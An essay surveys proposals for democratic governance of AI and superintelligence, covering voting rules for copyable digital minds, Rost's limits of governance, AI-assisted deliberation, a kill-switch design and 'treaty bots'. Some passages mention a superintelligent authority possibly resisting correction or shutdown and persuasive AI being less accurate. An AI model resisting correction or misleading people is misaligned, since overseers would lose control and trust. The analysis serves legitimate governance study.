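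Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows how voters' errors can cancel out. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and voters decide independently, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Voters who rely on the same misleading source can also make the same mistake, and adding more such voters does not help.

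Landemore's critics think that voters' errors about technical subjects often do run in one direction. Few people have any experience judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a fluent AI could mislead millions at once. But experts can share errors too. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British scientists studied radioactive contamination on the hills of Cumbria by fencing sheep into small plots. Local farmers warned that penning in hill sheep would harm their condition and spoil the results. The sociologist Brian Wynne reports that the scientists ignored this warning and later abandoned the experiment.

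The farmers knew about sheep but had no special knowledge of caesium. AI is probably similar. Benefit claimants, nurses and soldiers can notice how a system fails in their own lives well before its designers do, but they have no special insight into whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Public argument can improve a forecast by exposing hidden assumptions, but a majority vote would be a poor way to settle it.

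In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that much of AI does not exercise the kind of power that needs democratic authorisation. He also argues that broad participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions, demand time and money that some people do not have, create its own moral blind spots, and be a poor remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would rather make the agencies that already govern us more democratic.

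These are strong objections to holding a public consultation on every hiring tool. As Seger and colleagues also note, the people who turned up would tend to have free time and firm opinions. The objections are weaker for superintelligence. A system that could overpower a government would certainly exercise the kind of power that needs authorisation. No institution yet has the job of controlling such a system, so giving one that job would hardly duplicate existing work.

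In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but ask sceptics not to dismiss it too soon. They disagree with Himmelreich more about how much participation to add than about whether AI needs any democratic control, since he wants better public agencies to exercise that control.

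Governments can combine broad representation with expertise by choosing citizens at random and letting them question specialists. Ireland did this before it legalised abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair began discussing the subject in November 2016 and recommended change the following April. In a referendum in May 2018, about 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly gave people time to think, but the whole process took eighteen months, which could be too slow in a fast take-off.

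### What the 2025 Blueprint leaves open

Eighteen years after Cascio's talk, 29 researchers and policy experts, including Yoshua Bengio, published a detailed proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). The *Blueprint* addresses what they call bridge powers, countries with serious AI talent and resources that are too small to compete alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. In their view, everyone else must either depend on foreign systems or fall behind, unless they pool their computers, researchers and data.

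The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, with further computing spread among the members. Countries could contribute money, equipment, data or people. They could share the right to use the models equally or in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

Abecassis and colleagues say much less about decision-making. They want member states to oversee the partnership and appointed leaders to run it with considerable independence, "ensuring accountability without paralysis". That phrase resembles what Yudkowsky calls an "applause light", a statement that draws approval but carries little information, because nobody would argue for the opposite. Abecassis and colleagues do not propose a voting rule, a way to settle disputes or a procedure for dismissing the leaders.

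Suppose, for example, that the partnership has five members. Two each provide 35 per cent of the funding, and the other three each provide 10 per cent. The leaders report that their newest model could start to automate its own improvement. The two larger funders want to continue, and the three smaller ones want to stop.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| One vote for each country | Stop, by 3 votes to 2 |
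| Votes in proportion to funding | Continue, by 70 per cent to 30 |
| Every member must agree | No decision, so the work continues unless the rules say otherwise |
| The appointed leaders decide | Whatever the leaders prefer |

All four arrangements fit the proposal and could involve only elected governments. Its precedents do not single out one of the four, because they followed different voting rules. Each member of CERN, the European physics laboratory, has one vote on its council. Intelsat, which ran communications satellites for over a hundred countries, weighted votes largely by each member's investment.

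The list of precedents also includes Cascio's example, the Human Genome Project. Its funders and laboratories coordinated mostly by agreement, and a scientist who disagreed could leave. Craig Venter left the US National Institutes of Health in 1992, and in 1998 he helped start a company that raced the public project. The competition did little harm and probably got the genome sequenced sooner. But if a member left a superintelligence partnership with its research and started a competing project, it could begin the kind of race the partnership was meant to make safer.

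The Blueprint therefore improves on Cascio's answer about who would take part and how they would share the work and the benefits, but leaves Yudkowsky's question unanswered. Abecassis and colleagues understandably leave out the voting rules, because governments would insist on negotiating these themselves, and a short memo meant to interest them in the idea might fail if it favoured large or small countries from the start. But the Blueprint also claims that the partnership would distribute power instead of concentrating it and would have democratic legitimacy, and both claims depend on the voting rules.

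Even with good rules, voters could influence decisions only indirectly. A citizen who disliked one of the leaders' decisions would have to persuade a national parliament to instruct its government, which would then need enough support from other governments to overrule the leaders. International bodies have always had this problem, but it would be worse in a partnership that values speed, because the leaders might train several new models before the complaint reached them.

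### When an appeal to democracy helps

An appeal to democracy blocks analysis when people use it to avoid a question they need to answer. Someone who says that an American project is safe because America is a democracy has not explained who could stop the president from misusing it. Critics of AI can make a similar mistake. Calling a forecast of superintelligence undemocratic does not make it less likely to come true, and saying that the public should decide does not help if the public is divided and nobody has said how to count people's views.

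A call for democratic AI is useful when it would lead someone to reject a plan they would otherwise have accepted. For example, requiring that voters be able to remove whoever is in charge counts against both a secret project under one director and giving permanent authority to an AI that everyone currently trusts. Analysts who consider only security and speed would miss these objections, and might ignore them deliberately if they expected to help run the project.

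In a fast take-off, neither an assembly of citizens nor a council of ministers could meet every time a model became more capable. But either body could decide in advance which results would require a pause, who would have to approve restarting, and what would happen if its members could not agree. Otherwise, whoever was running the model at the time would have to decide whether to pause or restart it.

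## Proposals for political institutions after superintelligence

Several researchers have tried to design institutions for a world in which AI is far more capable than the people it serves. Any such design must specify who decides, how they settle disputes, who can remove them, and what happens if the design is wrong. Democracies usually start by giving each adult citizen one vote, but that rule would stop working if some citizens could copy themselves.

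### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

Suppose a country grants citizenship to one digital mind, a person who runs as software. The mind and its copies each make one new copy a day, so after n days there are 2ⁿ of them.

| Day | Digital citizens | Enough to |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | Exceed Joe Biden's combined winning margin in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Outnumber the people in an average US House district |
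| 33 | About 8.6 billion | Outvote everyone on Earth |
| 34 | About 17.2 billion | Win a two-thirds majority against everyone on Earth |

The copies would need computers to run on, and nobody could build computers that fast for long. But even if the number of copies doubled only once a month, there would be a million new voters in twenty months. Many constitutions require a two-thirds majority for amendments, but if the copies doubled every day, that requirement would delay them by only one day.

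Nobody knows whether software can be conscious. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that suitably designed software can be, and that its interests could then matter as much as a human's. The paper points out that under ordinary democratic principles, a large enough population of digital minds would control taxes, benefits and property law. Humans might then lose elections, and if everyone received the same basic income, it could fall below what a human needs to survive, because a digital mind could live on much less.

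*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two ideas. One is that a single digital mind might get more well-being than any human could from the same resources, and the other is that digital minds might have strong claims because there are so many of them. The voting problem requires only large numbers, so it would arise even if every digital mind were exactly like a human one. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post, considers such a case, asking what would happen to democracy if people could copy human minds that had been turned into software.

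A country could change its voting rules in several ways:

| Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|
| No votes for digital minds | They must obey laws they have no say in |
| One vote per lineage, which a mind shares with its copies | Copies that have grown apart still share one vote |
| Limits on copying | The government has to inspect private computers |
| A waiting period before new minds can vote | The new voters arrive later, but in the same numbers |

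Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging limits on digital minds' reproduction and voting by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably set quotas or make parents put up money for each child's upkeep. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their duplicates. Similar rules could therefore be fair to digital minds. The same test counts against denying digital minds the vote altogether, since few people would accept that for human clones.

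If a digital mind and its copies had to share one vote, copying would bring no extra political power. Someone who made 999 copies of themselves would still have only one vote in total, a thousandth for each of them. This seems less fair once the copies have lived apart for twenty years and come to disagree. The rule would also be easy to evade, because a company could separately train a million minds with the same politics, and none would be a copy of another. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat all the minds one company created as a single lineage with one vote.

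Limiting how many copies a digital mind can make of itself would avoid the need to divide votes among copies, but someone would have to enforce the limit. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society would need to govern what happens on any computer able to house a digital mind, including privately owned ones. They suggest an AI inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then erases its memory of everything it saw. That could protect privacy if the inspector worked as promised. But a government that could search every computer and decide who may reproduce would have enormous power over its opponents.

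*New in Draft*, a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million AI duplicates just before an election. The post says that a seven-year waiting period, like those for immigrants seeking citizenship, could just delay political chaos by a few elections. A yearly quota would do more to prevent this. If new digital voters could increase the electorate by only 1 per cent a year, they would take about seventy years to match the number of human voters. However, digital minds may think thousands of times faster than humans, and for a mind running a thousand times faster, a seventy-year wait would feel like seventy thousand years.

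All of these rules assume that officials can count digital minds. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply on LessWrong, calls Bostrom and Shulman's approach too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because human categories may no longer apply after an intelligence explosion. Suppose a mind splits into a thousand copies each morning and merges them at night. It is hard to say whether it is one citizen or a thousand, and the answer might depend on the time of day the vote is held.

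Humans might not need a majority of votes if digital minds wanted to protect them. Shulman and Bostrom think the future economy could be so rich that humans would do extremely well with 0.01 per cent of its resources, leaving the rest to digital minds. To make the arrangement last, people could create a large majority of digital minds that were motivated to uphold it and to build successors with the same motivation. But a dictator could use the same method to win every election. In both cases, whoever designed the voters would have made the real decision, and the votes could not show whether the arrangement was good.

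### Authorities that people cannot understand

Even with fair voting rules, people might struggle to control an authority far more intelligent than they were. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. He tests this by imagining a superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking whether countries are complying with a treaty. A constitution limits its powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs regular reauthorisation. The system also tries to do its job, so any remaining problems are not simply failures of alignment.

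In his April 2026 paper, he sets six requirements for legitimate government and applies each one first to an existing institution and then to the superintelligent system.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Problem with a superintelligent authority | What a solution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Courts that use secret software in sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New theory |
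| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its answers | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, appointed for six months | It may be able to resist | Technical progress, perhaps |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Nobody can stop it from interfering in people's lives | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest effective level | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It keeps gaining powers | Better institutions |
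| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost considers four of the failures structural: those of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. They would occur however engineers built the system, but better institutions might repair the last two. For resilience, several AI systems could check one another, so that one failure did not bring down the whole government. For subsidiarity, an independent body could enforce the limits on the authority's role. Enforcing them would be difficult, because legislatures might keep giving a successful system more work, and it might also gain powers in a crisis or wherever the limits were vague.

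The philosopher John Rawls thought that political power is legitimate only if the government can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, an idea he called public reason. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its maker kept the method secret. People could have understood the method if the maker had published it, but they might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if they could see all of it. A government that relied on that reasoning might then be unable to justify its decisions in the way Rawls required.

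Rost expects that humans will usually be unable to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning, because a system that reasoned only in ways they could follow would lose the advantage that made it useful. This argument overlooks that some answers are hard to find but easy to check, as when a student follows a proof that only a genius could have discovered. A superintelligent authority could rule on such questions without making citizens take its reasons on trust. But citizens could not easily check its answers to many political questions, such as whether a new tax would prevent a war in twenty years' time.

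The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's life without their control, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still not free. When officials have this kind of power, the usual remedy is to restrict their authority or replace them. Both remedies might fail if the power came from superior intelligence instead of an office.

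These failures could also occur together. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still see that inflation is too high, and politicians can replace its governor. Nearly every check on a superintelligent authority would require overseers to judge its work, so if they couldn't, they would lose several checks at once.

One objection is that the result is circular. The requirements come from theories in which citizens are expected to understand and challenge their rulers, so an authority that nobody can understand is bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements. This shows that it is possible to pass the test, but none of those institutions is beyond human understanding. His better reply is that the failure reveals what the theories had always taken for granted.

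### Would trustworthy AI advisers solve the problem?

Rost imagines one superintelligent system and human overseers who cannot match it. An alternative scenario would also give everyone an honest AI adviser as capable as that system.

There is some evidence that people can judge arguments between better-informed AI systems. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. Because the judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, the experiment is better evidence about secret reasoning than about reasoning too difficult for humans.

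Advisers could help most when citizens can separate facts from values. If the authority wanted to close a port, an adviser could confirm that this would probably stop an epidemic, and citizens could decide whether it was worth the lost jobs. Advisers would help less if the decision combined thousands of trade-offs that no human could follow. An adviser could then tell citizens only that the decision was sound, as an engineer tells passengers that a bridge is safe.

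People would also need to know that their AI advisers were honest, which Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge could be difficult even if they were. They suggest that each person could rely on someone able to verify one AI system, and that people could accept a conclusion if different verified systems agreed on it. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if one company had trained all the systems. An adviser's popularity would also be a poor guide to its honesty. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

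Non-domination would be harder to achieve, because an adviser could reveal that the authority was abusing its power but be unable to stop it. Citizens would need to control enough computing power, electricity and machines to resist. The argument therefore still holds when people have only good advice, but it is much weaker if many groups control AI systems as powerful as the authority's. Rost mentions this arrangement but does not analyse it.

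### Deep democracy

Some proposals would build democracy into the AI's goals. *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes aligning AGI with a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. The aim is to avoid both a dictator and a majority that takes everything with 51 per cent of the vote.

In the discussion below the post, a reader asked what would happen if 49 per cent of people wanted to spread nature through space, 1 per cent cared about the suffering of wild animals, and everyone else was indifferent. An ordinary vote could easily ignore the 1 per cent. John answered that people might strike a bargain to spread nature in forms that could not suffer, or to include measures to improve animals' lives.

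The post leaves the method open. It could involve voting, AI representatives that bargain with one another, markets among people with roughly equal wealth, or even a dictator chosen by lottery. In the comments, John favours Nash bargaining, in which each person scores how much better each option is than what would happen if they failed to agree. The option with the highest product of scores wins.

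Another reader, who had experimented with this method, warned that the result depends heavily on the default. In the reader's example, one worldview cares about suffering everywhere and the other cares mainly about what happens nearby:

| Default | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's present course | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | B |
| The worst possible world | 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 | 10,004 × 8 = 80,032 | A |

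The winner changes even though nobody's values have changed, so whoever chooses the default has a great deal of power over the result. John accepted that defaults were a problem and had not thought much about them.

Copying is a problem for this method too. Suppose one human bargains with n copies of a digital mind over a fixed amount of resources, and the copies all want to spend it on the same project. If nobody gets anything without a deal, Nash bargaining gives the human a share of

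1 ÷ (n + 1)

With one digital mind, the human gets half. With 999, the human gets a thousandth.

One reader made the most probing criticism in the thread, arguing that the proposal was underspecified. A system that responds to everyone's values sounds good by definition, but any real one would have to trade some values off against others. The reader also doubted that the world needed a central system for combining values, since people already get more of what they want by trading, and redistribution could help those with little to trade. It might be better to have no AI ruling the world, even one that ruled according to everyone's values.

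John agreed with much of this and said he often imagined deep democracy as a market with a lot of redistribution. That makes deep democracy a useful standard for comparing institutions, but it is not yet a design for one, because it does not specify who could correct an AI that had misunderstood what people valued, or who would settle a dispute about whether it had.

### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more listed companies build AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. Company law already covers many questions about how to govern such a project. Directors would run each company, shareholders could vote to replace them, and courts would settle disputes. The host government could block a dangerous product or stop development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom describes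 the present situation as an imperfect version of this model and says he does not hold the idea with great conviction.

Shares solve the copying problem, because a shareholder who made a thousand copies of themselves would have no more shares to divide among them. But shares give more votes to people with more money. Even widely held shares might not spread power widely, since Bostrom suggests that some could carry 1,000 votes each and others one. If a company issued a million shares with one vote each and 2,000 with 1,000 votes each, the owners of the 2,000 would have two thirds of the votes but receive only 0.2 per cent of the profits.

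Bostrom argues that his model would still spread ownership more equally than a project owned by the United States. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. The figure would be 0.96 for a US project, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 96 per cent of humanity would have none.

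Open investment would include more countries than that national project, but it could give a small group of rich people more control. In the national project, the 1 per cent of the world's people with the largest stakes would have about 24 per cent of the total. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 per cent own almost half of all wealth, and share ownership is probably even more concentrated.

Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders will have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it, and that influential Americans who own shares will oppose attempts to seize it. He also suggests a kill switch. Several foreign countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending a signal. If there were nine countries and the data centres needed four signals, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs, but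 no country could do so alone.

These protections might stop a president from seizing AGI, but they could also stop a newly elected Congress from taking over a company that had become dangerous. It is also unclear whether property rights would hold when they mattered most. The US government was willing to threaten Anthropic over two clauses in a contract, and it would be much more tempted by a company close to superintelligence.

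Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in a fast take-off, so the outcome would depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. He suggests placing government representatives inside the AI company or forming a public-private partnership. Either would improve oversight, but it would also bring together the president and the company, the pair that could most easily carry out a coup.

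The model is mainly for the period before full superintelligence. Bostrom hopes that by the end of that period, people will better understand what they need and have superintelligent advisers to help them. But if the design was wrong, the company's largest shareholders might by then be powerful enough to prevent a better one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours an intergovernmental project modelled on Intelsat. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, and avoid permanent decisions where possible. Like the partnership in the 2025 *Blueprint*, it would need governments to agree to share control. Bostrom doubts they could agree quickly enough, and notes that Intelsat never had a monopoly because the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival system.

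### AI for voters and their representatives

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall would keep existing democracies and use AI to improve them. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he proposes tools to help people understand politics, agents to represent them, and rules to keep AI companies from controlling the tools and agents. Voters could still choose and remove their rulers, so the constitution would survive if a tool failed.

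Hall bases some of his optimism on a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, which found that where local newspapers covered representatives more closely, Americans knew more about them and the representatives worked harder. AI could inform people about their representatives in places that have lost their newspapers. It could also attend every school board meeting on a parent's behalf, point out decisions that affected her children, and file a comment before the deadline.

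Hall's own experiments show that present systems are far from doing this reliably. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Another system matched professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording reversed its advice. Agents given repetitive work more often began to voice Marxist-style grievances. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing.

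He treats these as engineering problems and wants to test such agents first where mistakes matter little. That is sensible, but small trials may not reveal what happens when millions of people use the same model and one misleading sentence in a ballot proposal fools all their agents at once.

Ownership of AI agents is a harder problem, because a company could train its agent not to file a complaint against the company, even when a citizen asks it to. Hall wants technical guarantees that an agent follows its user's instructions. He also notes that companies can rewrite the constitutions they publish for their models whenever they like. He suggests a constitutional convention for AI, and conditional promises by companies to let outsiders halt their work if their competitors do the same.

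Hall admits that public pressure, competition and the threat of regulation are each currently too weak to make companies give up power. He also does not want to slow AI down, which leaves little time to develop the institutions he proposes. He discloses that he advises Meta and the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, both of which have a financial interest in how governments regulate AI.

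### Can AI help people agree?

Researchers have tested one part of this programme, the use of AI to help people discuss political questions. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Researchers put British participants into small groups and asked each person to write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might support. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

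The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting views as well as the majority's. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

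A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false claim. Nobody had to live with the results, and people may find it easier to agree on a paragraph about immigration than on a law that will affect their own town.

Other experiments have been less ambitious. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations, and gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing what people thought about guns. Sara Fish and colleagues (2023) used AI to write five statements instead of one compromise, so that each could represent a different part of the public. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93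 of 100 Americans said the statements represented them mostly or perfectly. This method is good at showing where people disagree, but somebody still has to choose between their views.

People may not want AI to run their discussions. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected its quality to be lower. If the people who distrust AI stay away, the remaining participants will agree more easily but represent the public less well.

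Such discussions affect AI only if companies act on the results. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's public consultation on Claude's principles as first steps, and proposes levels for measuring how democratic a company's decisions have become. Rost cites research in which principles written by the public guided a model's behaviour as effectively as principles written by experts. Companies therefore cannot easily claim that public involvement would make their models worse, though they may still refuse to be bound by it.

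### Making democracy permanent

Superintelligence could let people who build good institutions protect them permanently. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement or a constitution indefinitely. Human officials retire and their successors may have different values, but an AI enforcer could pass its commitments on to exact copies. Such systems could protect minority rights, but they could also keep a tyranny in power.

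Bostrom and Shulman see good reasons to want more stability. If AI sped up politics a hundredfold, a country that has one revolution a century would have one every year, and few people could live a normal lifespan through that many upheavals.

Letting a legislature change any part of the constitution can also be dangerous. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote met the two-thirds requirement for changing the constitution, but the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers surrounded the building. Partly for this reason, Germany's present constitution protects its democratic principle from amendment.

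But a country can also try to make an injustice permanent. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to avoid a civil war, but the war began anyway and the amendment was never ratified. If it had been, and if treaty bots had existed to enforce it, slavery might still be legal.

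Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove people's desire to reverse them. A constitution that made only free elections and free criticism permanent would be consistent with this advice, but someone would still have to interpret those protections. For example, people might disagree about whether giving votes to digital minds would extend democracy or end it. A treaty bot would have to settle that disagreement using a definition of democracy that people wrote before the question arose.

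A less rigid option is to delay constitutional changes. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by voting for the same change twice, with a general election in between. This gives voters a chance to replace the legislators before the change takes effect, but it would also give someone time to create enough digital voters to form a majority.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a saved earlier version of a digital mind approve or veto later modifications after seeing their effects, as a safeguard against unwise changes. A country could similarly require approval for a proposed change from the electorate as it stood when the change was first proposed. This would stop anyone from winning by creating new voters, but it would also let existing voters exclude everyone else for as long as they liked.

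Swiss men once had the power to decide whether women could vote in national elections. About two thirds voted against it in 1959, and about two thirds voted in favour in 1971. They could reverse their decision because nothing had made it permanent.
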